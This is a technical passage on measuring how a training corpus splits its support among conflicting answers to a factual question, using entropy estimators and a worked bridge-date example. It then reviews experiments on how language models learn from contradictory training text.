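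Normalised entropy, $H/\log K$, measures how evenly the support is spread over the answers that have any. It runs from 0 to 1 and is undefined when there is only one answer. It is useful for describing balance but is a poor headline measure of conflict because it does not show how many answers there are. Palma, Zocchi and colleagues (2022), in *New confidence interval methods for Shannon index*, simulated communities of 4 and 80 species that both had a normalised entropy of 0.9, although their effective numbers of species were about 3.5 and 51. Normalised entropy can also rise when conflict falls. If the ten documents for 1890 were removed, the entropy for the bridge would drop from 0.90 to 0.64, but the normalised entropy would rise from 0.82 to 0.92.

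The leading share is the chance that a randomly chosen supporting document gives the most popular year. The margin is the leading share minus the second-largest share. Neither reflects the whole distribution. If 60 documents give 1887 and the other 40 all give 1889, the leading share is 0.6, the margin is 0.2 and there are 1.96 effective answers. If those 40 documents each gave a different year instead, the leading share would still be 0.6, but the margin would nearly triple to 0.59 and there would be 8.6 effective answers. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) warns of the same effect in experiments on contradictory training data. If false answers make up half the data and take $N$ different forms, each form has a share of only $0.5/N$, so the true answer is more common than any single false one.

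Entropy usually falls when the leading share rises. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tracked both through 300 chains of model reasoning, and in all but two chains, both measures gave the same result on whether the answers were steadily converging. But entropy and the leading share can also rise together. If the answers go from two with equal shares to one with a share of 0.6 and four with 0.1 each, the leading share rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and entropy rises from 0.69 to 1.23.

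The effective number and the leading share belong to one family, the Hill numbers, which *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) defines as

$$D_q = \Big(\sum_a p_a^q\Big)^{1/(1-q)} .$$

A larger $q$ gives rare answers less influence. $D_0$ is the number of answers, $D_1$ (taken as a limit) is $e^H$, and as $q$ grows without bound, $D_q$ approaches 1 divided by the leading share. For the raw bridge counts, these three values are 3, 2.45 and 1.67. $D_2$, which is 2.17 for the same counts, is a sensible second measure when a researcher distrusts the counts for the rarest answers.

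| Measure | Question | 60, 30, 10 | 54, 15, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy $H$ | How uncertain is the answer in a random supporting document? | 0.898 nats | 0.637 nats |
| Effective number $e^H$ | How many equally supported answers would be as divided? | 2.45 | 1.89 |
| Normalised entropy $H/\log K$ | How even is the support among the answers found? | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Leading share | How dominant is the most popular answer? | 0.60 | 0.76 |
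| Margin | How far ahead of its closest rival is it? | 0.30 | 0.55 |

All five measures would stay the same if the counts for 1887 and 1890 were swapped, so the researcher must also report which answer has the higher count. The measures also don't depend on which answer is true. Similarly, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* that a fall in the entropy of a model's answers does not necessarily make a correct answer more probable.

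### Why total support matters

Counts of 6, 3 and 1 give the same shares as 60, 30 and 10, and therefore the same value for every measure in the table, but the second set gives a model ten times as much support to learn from. *NanoKnow* (2026) counted the documents in one model's training corpus that contained the answer to a question and that a language model had verified. The trained model answered questions with frequent answers more than twice as accurately as questions with rare ones. Total support therefore has to appear next to any measure of conflict.

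It also determines how precise the measure is, but only if the counts are a sample. Someone who has read every relevant document in a model's actual training corpus knows the shares in that corpus exactly, and has nothing to correct. Sampling error matters if the researcher classified only some of the passages or is using one corpus as a substitute for another. (No statistical correction will fix a substitute corpus that is systematically different.)

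### Correcting for a small sample

An entropy calculated from a sample is, on average, too low. Suppose the documents in a large corpus are evenly split between the answers 1887 and 1889, so the entropy is 0.69 nats, and a researcher reads two of them at random. The two documents agree half the time, giving an estimate of 0, and disagree half the time, giving an estimate of 0.69. The average estimate is 0.35, half the true value.

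A Taylor expansion gives the approximate size of this bias. Let $p_a$ now be the true share of an answer and $\hat p_a$ its share in a sample of $N$ documents. Then

$$H(\hat p) \approx H(p) - \sum_a (1+\log p_a)(\hat p_a - p_a) - \frac12 \sum_a \frac{(\hat p_a-p_a)^2}{p_a}.$$

The middle term averages zero, because a sample share is as likely to err upwards as downwards in expectation. For independent documents, the average of $(\hat p_a-p_a)^2$ is $p_a(1-p_a)/N$, so the average shortfall is

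$$\frac12\sum_a \frac{1-p_a}{N} = \frac{K-1}{2N}.$$

The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount to the estimate. With three answers, the correction is 0.01 nats at $N=100$ and 0.10 nats at $N=10$. It therefore raises the estimate from 0.90 to 0.91 for counts of 60, 30 and 10, but from 0.90 to 1.00 for counts of 6, 3 and 1, which is close to the three-answer maximum of 1.10.

$K$ should be the number of possible answers, but this is rarely known. The usual substitute is the number of distinct answers in the sample (*The Harmonic Entropy Estimator*, 2025). With one document, or several that agree, that number is 1, so the correction is 0 and the estimate stays at 0 even if documents outside the sample disagree.

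The Miller–Madow correction also fails when there are many answers relative to the sample size. Three documents that give three different years have an entropy of 1.10 nats, the maximum for three answers, but the correction raises it to 1.43. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports a more severe failure for a quantity whose uncorrected estimate is too high rather than too low. With many categories relative to the data, the correction averaged 3.7 bits and pushed the result below zero.

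Better estimators exist for such cases. The Chao–Shen estimator starts from the coverage $C$, the estimated share of the support that belongs to answers already seen. If $f_1$ answers appear exactly once, then $C = 1 - f_1/N$, and the entropy estimate is

$$\hat H_{\mathrm{CS}} = -\sum_a \frac{C\hat p_a \log (C\hat p_a)}{1-(1-C\hat p_a)^N}.$$

The denominator is the estimated chance of seeing the answer at least once, so answers that a sample could easily miss get more weight. For counts of 6, 3 and 1, the coverage is 0.9 and the estimate is 1.06 nats.

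In *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) compared six entropy estimators with the plain one on word frequencies in five languages. Nearly all six were more accurate than the plain estimator at every sample size. When they reran a study of grammatical gender and adjectives, a better estimator nearly halved the reported effect. But most factual questions have only a handful of answers, far fewer than the thousands of words in a language. With three answers and 100 independent documents, the choice of estimator hardly matters.

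### Smoothing with a Dirichlet prior

Another option is to add a small number $\alpha$ to each count before calculating the shares:

$$\tilde p_a = \frac{s_a+\alpha}{N+K\alpha}.$$

This is the mean of the researcher's beliefs about the share after seeing the counts, if those beliefs began as a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of shares. It is equivalent to adding $\alpha$ imaginary documents to each answer's count. $K$ includes listed answers with no support, so they also get shares above zero. With $\alpha=1$, counts of 6, 3 and 1 become 7, 4 and 2, and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 0.98. For counts of 60, 30 and 10, it rises only to 0.91.

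Calculating the entropy of the smoothed shares is not the same as averaging the entropy over the beliefs. Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2015), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions*, give the formula for the average,

$$\psi(A+1) - \sum_a \frac{s_a+\alpha}{A}\,\psi(s_a+\alpha+1), \qquad A=N+K\alpha,$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For 6, 3 and 1 it gives 0.91 instead of 0.98. The average is lower for the same reason that the sample estimate is too low: entropy is concave, so the average entropy of several distributions is at most the entropy of their average.

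Smoothing has a serious drawback here because it mixes scarcity with conflict. For example, if three years are listed and the only document gives 1887, the smoothed shares with $\alpha=1$ are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Their entropy is 1.04 nats, higher than for the bridge's 60, 30 and 10. Those shares may fairly describe what a reader of one document should believe, but the corpus contains no disagreement. Reporting total support is meant to keep scarcity and conflict separate.

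The result also depends on $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.1$, the same document gives 0.54. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025), which applies a Dirichlet prior to the meanings of sampled model answers, treats $\alpha$ as a setting to choose and tests how sensitive its results are to $\alpha$. Jiao and colleagues prove that no choice of $\alpha$ achieves the best possible worst-case error when there are many categories. The headline entropy should use unsmoothed shares, but smoothing is still useful when a later calculation requires nonzero shares, as some divergences between the corpus and a model do.

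### Bootstrap intervals and copied documents

A bootstrap interval describes how much the entropy might vary from sample to sample. The program draws $N$ documents at random, with replacement, from the original $N$ and recalculates the entropy. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the percentile interval.

This interval tends to lie too low because each resample adds the downward bias again. In *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026), the 95% interval ran from 1.10 to 1.19 bits per character, below the estimate of 1.201. In *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows*, DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues (2013) use this drop to estimate the bias. They correct for it by subtracting the average bootstrap entropy from twice the original estimate.

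Palma and colleagues tested several 95% confidence intervals for entropy in 27 simulated settings with 10 to 500 individuals. They counted an interval as acceptable in a setting if it contained the true entropy at least 80% of the time. The percentile interval met this standard in only 41% of the settings. The bootstrap-t interval, which scales each resample's deviation by that resample's own standard error, met it in 89%. A formula based on the Miller–Madow correction met it in 74% and needs no resampling. For counts of 60, 30 and 10, that formula gives an interval of 0.79 to 1.02 nats. For counts of 6, 3 and 1, it gives 0.55 to 1.47 nats. Since the entropy of three answers cannot exceed 1.10 nats, ten documents are enough to show some disagreement but little more.

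If the counts were corrected by hand, the program should also resample the labelled passages from which the precision came.

All of these methods assume that documents are independent, but copied documents are not. Suppose 21 of the 30 documents for 1889 are one article on 21 websites. If the corpus happened not to include that article, the count would fall by 21, a much larger change than the formula for independent documents allows for. The effective sample size estimates how many independent documents would be equally informative. Its usual formula is $1/\sum_g w_g^2$, which treats each article as a single source with weight $w_g$, its share of all the documents. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) identifies this formula as the Hill number of order 2. Here one source has a weight of 0.21 and 79 others have 0.01 each, so the effective sample size is about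 19, not 100. The Miller–Madow correction therefore grows from 0.01 to about 0.05 nats.

The bootstrap should likewise draw whole groups of copies, just as *Entropy of Ukrainian* resampled entire sessions instead of single observations. The copies can still count toward the shares. Counting each article once would change the counts to 60, 10 and 10 and give an entropy of 0.74, which measures how much the writers disagree.

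### Compatible answers counted as rivals

Even an exact entropy can mislead if the list of answers is wrong. Suppose the researcher lists "May 1887" separately from "1887", with 20 of the 60 documents. The entropy for the bridge rises from 0.90 to 1.28 nats, although no document has changed. A rule that DeDeo and colleagues call consistency under coarse-graining gives the exact effect of merging two answers:

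$$H(p_1,p_2,p_3) = H(p_1,\,p_2+p_3) + (p_2+p_3)\,H\!\left(\tfrac{p_2}{p_2+p_3},\tfrac{p_3}{p_2+p_3}\right).$$

The last term is the part that disappears. For "1887" and "May 1887" it is $0.6 \times 0.64 = 0.38$.

The same rule separates conflict from variety. The researcher groups compatible answers and splits the total entropy into a part between groups, which measures conflict, and a part within groups, which measures variety. For the fire triangle, heat, fuel and oxygen form one group, so all 1.1 nats are variety and the conflict is 0. The split works only if every answer belongs to exactly one group, so the researcher should leave passages too vague to place in one group, such as "the late 1880s", out of the shares and count them separately.

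Whoever or whatever groups the answers should also see the question. "May 1887" and "1887" agree as answers to a question about the year, but only "May 1887" fully answers a question about the month. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. Its uncertainty score separated wrong model answers from right ones slightly better when it took the question into account (AUROC 0.759) than when it did not (0.742). AUROC here is the chance that the score ranks a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one.

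### Near and distant numbers

The entropy would still be 0.898 if the three years were 1887, 1907 and 1917. For numerical answers, Rao's quadratic entropy takes the distances into account:

$$Q = \sum_{a,b} p_a\,p_b\,|x_a-x_b| ,$$

where $x_a$ is the year. This is the average gap between the years in two documents drawn at random. It is 1.14 years for 1887, 1889 and 1890, and 11.4 years for the more distant set. Some authors count each pair of answers only once, which halves the result, so it is worth stating the formula.

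If an effective number is preferable, *Representational Rényi heterogeneity* (2019) describes a version, due to Leinster and Cobbold, in which similar answers count partly as the same. Define the similarity of two years as $S_{ab} = e^{-u|x_a-x_b|}$. The counterpart of $e^H$ is then

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_a p_a \log \sum_b S_{ab}\,p_b\Big).$$

With $u=1$ per year, the bridge has 1.95 effective answers instead of 2.45. With $u=0.5$, it has 1.55. Nothing in the corpus determines which value of $u$ is right. The average gap in years doesn't require choosing $u$ and seems the better default.

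Neither should replace the plain entropy in a comparison with a model's probabilities, because the training loss does not depend on how close a wrong prediction is to the answer in the text. When the text reads 1887, a model that predicts 1888 incurs the same loss as one that predicts 1687 with the same confidence.

### Answers missing from the list

Suppose 20 more documents give years not on the list. Leaving them out keeps the entropy at 0.90. Putting them in one "other" category raises it to 1.20, which is correct if they all give the same year. If all 20 give different years, the coarse-graining rule adds $\tfrac{20}{120}\log 20 = 0.50$, for a total of 1.70. The true value lies between 1.20 and 1.70. If that range is too wide, the researcher has to read the 20 documents and add their answers to the list.

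When the list comes from a sample of passages, the coverage estimate gives some indication of how much is missing. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, use it for a similar problem, meanings missing from a sample of ten model answers. If ten documents split 6, 3 and 1 among three years, one document gives a year that no other does, so roughly a tenth of the support may belong to years not yet seen. This calculation needs the reader's uncorrected counts, because corrected counts no longer show which answers occurred once.

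### Sources of unequal weight

The counts so far give every document equal weight. If the developer trained on some sources more often than others, each document should count as many times as it appeared in training. Suppose the ten documents for 1890 come from an encyclopedia that the developer repeated three times. The weighted counts are then 60, 30 and 30, the entropy rises to 1.04 nats, and there are 2.83 effective answers. Developers rarely publish these weights, so for most models the best available check is to try a few plausible values and see how much the entropy changes.

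Weighting sources by reliability helps establish which answer is correct. A historian trying to date the bridge's opening, for example, might give the county records ten times the weight of a travel blog. The weighted counts would probably be a worse guide to what the model learned, however, because the training loss does not weight documents by reliability. Reliability-weighted figures therefore belong in a separate column beside the unweighted ones.

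### What to report

*Knowledge Integration and Diffusion* (2014) observes that every measure of diversity depends on judgements about which categories to use, which items belong in each and how far apart the categories are. A study of conflicting support should therefore state its corpus, unit of counting, rule for merging answers and any weights. It should also report at least the figures below for each question. The bridge values use the corrected counts and assume that a reader checked every document, that none is a copy and that none gives an unlisted year.

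| Figure | Aldermoor Bridge |
|---|---|
| Support count of each answer | 1887: 54; 1889: 15; 1890: 2 |
| Support for unlisted answers | 0 |
| Total support | 71 |
| Effective sample size after grouping copies | 71 |
| Entropy, uncorrected, with 95% interval | 0.64 nats (0.48 to 0.82) |
| Effective number of answers | 1.89 |
| Leading answer, its share and its margin | 1887, 0.76, 0.55 |

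## What training on conflicting claims does to a model

In theory, a model that minimises its training loss gives each answer a probability equal to that answer's share of the training text. This is called frequency matching. To test how closely models do this in practice, researchers write the conflicting text themselves, so that they know the exact shares, and train models on it.

### Learning a split from identical contexts

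In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) tested a case very close to the theory. They counted how often each word follows each pair of words in TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories, and generated 100 million tokens of new text from those frequencies. In this text the next word depends only on the previous two, so the correct distribution after every pair is known. They then trained a small, 4-million-parameter transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) on the text and compared its probabilities with the correct ones.

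The error depended on how often a context occurred and how many continuations were plausible after it. The number of plausible continuations here is $e^H$, the same quantity as the effective number of answers. Among contexts that occurred equally often, the error was larger when more continuations were plausible. The model's entropy was consistently too high because it gave some probability to words that never followed the context.

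A simplified model of the output layer helps explain this. Suppose one context has $k$ equally common continuations in a vocabulary of $d$ tokens. Training moves the logit of each token at a rate equal to its share in the text minus its current probability. At the start, every token has probability $1/d$. The logits of the tokens that do follow the context therefore pull away from the others at a rate of

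$$\left(\frac1k-\frac1d\right)-\left(0-\frac1d\right)=\frac1k ,$$

which is half as fast for two answers as for one. Late in training, after time $t$, the remaining divergence from the correct distribution is about $k/t$ when $k$ is much smaller than $d$. Two answers then need roughly twice as much training as one to reach the same accuracy.

Each occurrence of a context also shows the model only one of the answers. A document that gives 1889 raises the probability of 1889 and lowers that of 1887, and the next document may do the opposite. In the simplified model, this noise keeps the error above a floor proportional to $(k-1)/k$, where $k$ is the number of answers. The floor is zero for one answer, and for two it is half the limit it approaches as $k$ grows.

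The experiments broadly agreed with this analysis. More parameters or more training steps helped all contexts about equally. Training on the full distribution instead of one sampled word at a time helped ambiguous contexts but made almost no difference to contexts with one continuation. Enlarging the vectors from which the model computes its logits did the same.

The Aldermoor Bridge has 2.45 effective answers, so by this account learning its split would take two or three times as much training as learning a single agreed year. That increase is modest compared with differences in how often the corpus mentions a fact, which can span several orders of magnitude. For most factual questions, low frequency is probably a larger source of error than conflicting answers.

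Zucchet and colleagues found a similar pattern in OLMo-2 1B, a model trained on natural text. They had to use the predictions of the larger OLMo-2 13B as a stand-in for the correct distribution, so some of the 1B model's apparent error may be error in the 13B model.

### Two biographies of the same person

Unlike word pairs, facts appear in varied wording across documents. Pham and colleagues generated biographies of 2,000 fictional people from a handful of templates. For 1,000 of these people, they added an altered biography with a different university or employer. The institutions' names were random strings such as "University of Ukopnwm", so no existing model could have learned them.

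They then continued training four existing models with 1.2 to 4 billion parameters. Each model had a mixed version, trained on all 3,000 biographies, and a clean version, trained on only each person's original biography.

Frequency matching predicts an even split for the people with two biographies. The mixed models gave the altered answer for 474 to 503 of the 1,000 people, depending on the model and the test. In GPT2-XL, the average difference between the probabilities of the two answers was also close to zero.

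Neither figure proves that the model split its probability between the two answers for any one person. A model that gave all its probability to the original answer for 500 people and to the altered one for the other 500 would produce both figures. Average entropy is more informative. By the last layer, it fell towards 0 in the clean GPT2-XL and rose towards 1 in the mixed version. An even split between two answers has an entropy of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, so the mixed model seems to have divided its probability between the answers for a typical person.

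Pham and colleagues used the logit lens to see where this division appears. The technique applies the model's output matrix to the hidden state of an earlier layer to show which token that layer would predict. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the entropies of the clean and mixed versions fell together through the middle layers and diverged only at layer 40. The other three models showed the same overall pattern.

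The researchers conclude that the model's prediction forms early and the conflict affects it only in the last layers. The evidence for this order is weaker than that for the final split, because the logit lens detects only information that the output matrix can already decode. Earlier layers could hold both answers in some other form.

They also intervened on the models to see which parts affect the answer. They targeted the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, and the individual heads that work in parallel inside each layer. In one test, they chose people about whom the mixed model gave the altered answer, replaced the output of one attention layer with the clean model's output, and checked whether the answer changed to the original. In another, they found the 30 heads that contributed most to the original answer and amplified them fivefold. They repeated both tests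 on disputed and changing facts from *DYNAMICQA*, again training on an original and an altered version of each text.

| Model | One layer replaced, fictional people | One layer replaced, real facts | 30 heads amplified, fictional people | 30 heads amplified, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 21.4% | 14.1% | 96.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.9% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 57.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 30.3% | 99.4% | 68.4% |
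| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 27.4% | 83.9% | 48.3% |

*Share of altered answers that changed to the original answer; for single layers, the best layer in each model.*

The most effective layer was always among the last few, which supports the claim that late layers help determine the answer. Interventions worked less well on real facts. Many of those facts had probably appeared in the models' original training data an unknown number of times, so the true shares are unknown too. Pham and colleagues also found fewer heads that supported only one of the two answers when the facts were real.

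The researchers looked for attention heads that handle conflict in general by selecting those that ranked among the top contributors for at least half of the people. Replacing these heads' outputs changed at most 52% of answers about fictional people and 29% of answers about real facts. The researchers think it more likely that separate pathways retrieve the competing answers and the stronger signal determines which one the model gives, but they concede that a finer search could still find a shared mechanism.

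These results all come from an even split between conflicting claims, and GPT2-XL was trained on its biographies 40 times. The experiment can't show whether a model would reproduce shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

### Correct and false solutions at equal frequency

For a fictional person, one university is as plausible as another, but a model can in principle work out which answer to a mathematics problem is right. This might give the truth an advantage beyond its frequency in the corpus. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* describes the most thorough test of this idea. The researcher generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, and put each problem in the corpus twice, once with a correct solution and once with a false one. He then trained models of 3.5 to 86 million parameters from scratch.

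In one corpus the errors were random, so each false solution contained its own mistake. In another the errors were coherent, meaning that all false solutions to a given type of problem used the same false rule, such as expanding $a(b+c)$ to $ab+c$.

Earlier work usually measured pair accuracy, the fraction of problems on which the model assigns a higher per-token probability to the correct solution than to one false solution. This overstates any preference for truth when errors can take several forms, because the false half of the corpus is divided among those forms. With 12 possible mistakes, about the average in this experiment, a model that matches corpus frequencies but cannot remember which mistake the corpus contained gives the correct solution 12 times the probability of any single mistake, so its pair accuracy is 100%.

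The study therefore adds up the probabilities of all the false solutions that the error generator could have produced:

$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)} .$$

A frequency-matching model scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the error can take.

| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: share of correct solution | Coherent errors: share of correct solution |
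|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest of these models gave the correct solution a share of probability 9 points higher than its share of the text. Measured by pair accuracy, the advantage appeared to be 37 points. The smaller models' low shares are not evidence that they preferred falsehoods, because small models also assign some probability to solutions that never occurred in training. On a related corpus with no errors, the smallest model gave the correct solution only 64% of the total probability. On a different corpus, in which each problem appeared with either a correct or a false solution, the share was 50.2% for the smallest model and between 57.6% and 59.4% for the others. The results from the two corpora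 with errors agree only at 86 million parameters.

Coherent errors were about as probable as correct solutions. The correct solutions' share was a little below 50%, mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter and models tend to assign more probability to shorter strings. Among solutions of equal length, the correct solutions' share ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

A test on Wikipedia text gave a similar result. The researcher replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan", and mixed the altered paragraphs with unaltered ones in equal parts. The models preferred the original paragraph in 46% to 49% of pairs. Pair accuracy is less misleading here because each paragraph has only one false version, although the false versions were longer on average.

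### Why the structure of errors matters

An earlier version of the study claimed that models prefer truth because a correct system of rules takes less information to describe than a false one. It predicted that more complicated false systems would lose more probability. Two experiments seemed to support this, but both results disappear when all the false solutions are counted, so the current version withdraws the claim.

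In one experiment, the number of false rules for each type of problem rose from one to two. Pair accuracy rose from 47% to 79%, but the correct share stayed at 48%. In the other, a single false rule added an offset from a table, and the table grew from 1 entry to 64. The 86-million-parameter model's correct share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against the one false solution in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against every offset the table could have supplied. The model had not learned which offset went with which problem, so it spread its probability over many of them.

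Whether the model can predict the error from the problem does seem to matter. The researcher trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on unseen problems. The correct share was 54.5% to 56.8% with random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% with coherent errors. When he made the error depend on the last digit of one number in the problem, a pattern that the models could learn, the correct share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%.

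These results do not establish that the models had come to prefer the false system. In the model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer still held a 65% share against the particular false answer that the pattern selected. The lower share could also mean that the model was less sure of the correct answer, and the saved results cannot separate these explanations. The finding on coherent errors also has an exception. With only one entry in the table of offsets, the false rule is perfectly consistent, yet the correct solution held 55.6%. The study has no tested explanation for this.

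Unequal frequencies had a strong effect. When a coherent false rule produced 60% of the solutions, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When the rule produced 80%, the model did so in 90% of pairs. These percentages are shares of pairs, not probabilities the model assigned to the false solution. A model that matched the frequencies perfectly would prefer the more common solution in every pair at either frequency, so the figures show only that the smallest model favoured it.

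The study did measure probabilities at unequal frequencies for random errors. With one, two and four errors for every correct solution, a model that matched the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50%, 33.3% and 20% of the probability. The 86-million-parameter model gave it more each time, at 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1%.

How errors divide among wrong answers also affects the output a user would see. When the 86-million-parameter models generated solutions by always choosing the most probable next token, the one trained with random errors solved 52.8% of the problems and the one trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%. The correct answer can be the most probable one simply because the wrong answers split the remaining probability.

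The same could happen with the bridge if its wrong years were scattered. But correct solutions have an additional advantage that the bridge's correct year probably lacks. Learning to differentiate a polynomial helps a model predict every correct derivative in the corpus, while no skill would help it predict that a bridge opened in 1887.

### Adding contradictions to a trained model

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CONFLICTBANK*, ran an earlier experiment on models that had already learned the facts in question. They took facts from Wikidata, changed one part of each, and had a language model write passages supporting each version. They then continued pretraining three models on 1.06 billion tokens of these passages, with original and altered text in ratios of 2:1, 1:1 and 2:3. A control run used only original text.

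At 2:1, the rate at which the models chose the original answer to multiple-choice questions fell by 41.5% for Llama2-7B and 37.6% for Mistral-7B. The rate fell further with more altered text. The set-up description lists Llama3-8B instead of Llama2-7B, so it's unclear which of those two models the 41.5% figure belongs to.

This appears to contradict frequency matching, although the ratios measure the support for each answer only roughly. If two passages supported the original answer to each question for every one that supported the altered answer, the original would remain the most probable, and a model that chose the most probable answer would still give it. But the ratios describe the whole mixture, and the share for a single fact may have been quite different. Some altered passages also described future events or another person with the same name, so they did not strictly contradict the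 original. The ratios also leave out the first round of pretraining, when the models had already been trained on text about these facts.

The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether the share of training text supporting an answer becomes the model's probability of giving it. It does suggest that a minority of contradictory text late in training can displace answers a model used to give. The models lost these answers only when working from memory. When the prompt included a passage supporting the original answer, they chose that answer as often as before, whatever the training mixture.

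### Contradictions within a document

The conflicting claims discussed so far were mostly in separate documents. When they occur in the same document, they also affect how much a model relies on its prompt. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer on biographies of 50,000 fictional people. Each training document contained two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in shuffled order. The researchers then gave the model prompts that contradicted what it had learned.

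When the paragraphs always agreed, the model followed the prompt, even for facts it had memorised with high confidence. When the researchers changed 1% of the details in the earlier paragraphs, the model's preference shifted during training from the prompt to its memory.

The training loss may explain this. When a person is mentioned again, the model can copy the detail from the first mention or recall it from memory. If the paragraphs always agree, copying is always right, so memory cannot improve on it. If 1% of the details disagree, copying is right about 99% of the time, so a model whose memory is more accurate than that does better by relying on memory.

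The shift also made the model worse at using prompts about people it had never encountered. By the end of training, it answered only 31.5% of such questions correctly. The loss was much smaller, with accuracy at 84.0%, when a few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely, as in natural text. In that setting, the model relied on memory for the most frequent people and on the prompt for the rarest.

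Kim and colleagues saw a similar shift in Pythia, a family of models with published checkpoints from throughout pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the 6.9-billion-parameter model answered from memory in 86.8% of conflicts and from the prompt in 5.3%. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, it answered from memory in 18.3% and from the prompt in 77.7%. Pythia's developers did not vary the consistency of its training text, so this result agrees with the synthetic one but does not confirm the cause.

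These results affect how to compare a model with its corpus. A prompt that includes a passage about the bridge mostly tests how much the model relies on that passage rather than on what it learned in training. The results also give another reason to count documents rather than occurrences. A model can predict most repeated mentions within a document by copying, so it probably learns less from them than it would from mentions in separate documents.

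### Facts that appear only once

Rarity in the training data also causes wrong answers. Kalai and Vempala's result about facts that occur only once in training uses the Good–Turing estimate, which also underlies the coverage term in the Chao–Shen estimator. Under this estimate, the proportion of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus occur once, about 20% of the probability belongs to birthdays that the corpus does not contain. A calibrated model must give roughly that much probability to statements it has never seen, and nearly all such statements are false.

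*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". It turns the model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if its probability exceeds $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements. The classifier faces a test set of which half is valid statements and half is random errors. In the version without prompts, the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

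$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta ,$$

where $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate, $|V|$ is the number of valid statements and $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the threshold. Birthdays make the bound large. Nothing distinguishes an unseen true birthday from a false one, so the classifier makes many mistakes, and with 364 wrong dates for every right one, $|V|/|E|$ is tiny.

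Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that models generated more false statements when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. They used 20,000 facts about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often each fact was repeated, drew 5,000 training statements, and fitted models that predict each item from the one before it.

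Miao and Kearns also gave extra weight to some of the training statements without changing the proportion of facts seen once. This made the models less calibrated and reduced their false statements, as the theory allows. Models this simple can also err by attaching the genre of someone else's film to a director. Miao and Kearns report that models with a longer memory made fewer errors but showed the same relationships, as did language models given facts in their prompts.

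Conflict and rarity therefore cause errors in different ways. If 1887 is the true year, a model whose answers match the 60/30/10 split among the documents will get 40% of its sampled answers wrong. More text in the same proportions would reduce errors caused by rarity, but not these. The wrong answers from a model that has learned the conflict should be 1889 or 1890, while a model that has barely learned about the bridge may answer 1874, which no document supports. Repeating documents can reduce errors about rare facts, but where documents disagree, it favours whichever answer is repeated, true or false.

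### When shares become probabilities

The evidence for frequency matching is strongest when a context recurs many times, only a few answers follow it, and those answers are equally easy to predict. When two arbitrary facts appear equally often and are repeated until the model has learned both, the model seems to split roughly evenly between them. With the one exception noted above, models also show little or no preference for the truth over a coherent set of errors that appears equally often.

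Several conditions make the model's probabilities differ from the shares in the corpus. Too little training on a context makes the distribution too flat and puts some probability on answers that the corpus never gives. If the model can work out one answer but not its rivals, that answer gets more probability than its share. Text from late in training may have more influence than its volume suggests, and instruction tuning can change which source of knowledge the model uses. For an isolated date such as the bridge's opening year, too little training is likely to be the most common of these problems, because the model can seldom work out either year from a rule.

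The important gap is that none of these experiments measured a model's answer probabilities after training on an uneven split of claims in varied wording. The experiments with word pairs included uneven splits, but the contexts were identical each time. The experiments with varied wording either used even splits or recorded which answer the model preferred without measuring its probability. A direct test would give each fictional person ten biographies, six with one university, three with another and one with a third, and check whether the trained model's probabilities come near 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Until someone runs it, the distribution of answers in the corpus is a reasonable first guess at what a base model has learned about a well-covered fact, but a poor one for a fact that the corpus barely mentions.

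## Comparing the corpus measure with a model's uncertainty

After measuring how a corpus divides its support among the answers to a question, a researcher measures how a model divides its probability among the same answers. Ordinary choices about how to question the model can more than halve its apparent uncertainty, so the method matters as much here as it did for the corpus counts.

### Reading probabilities from tokens

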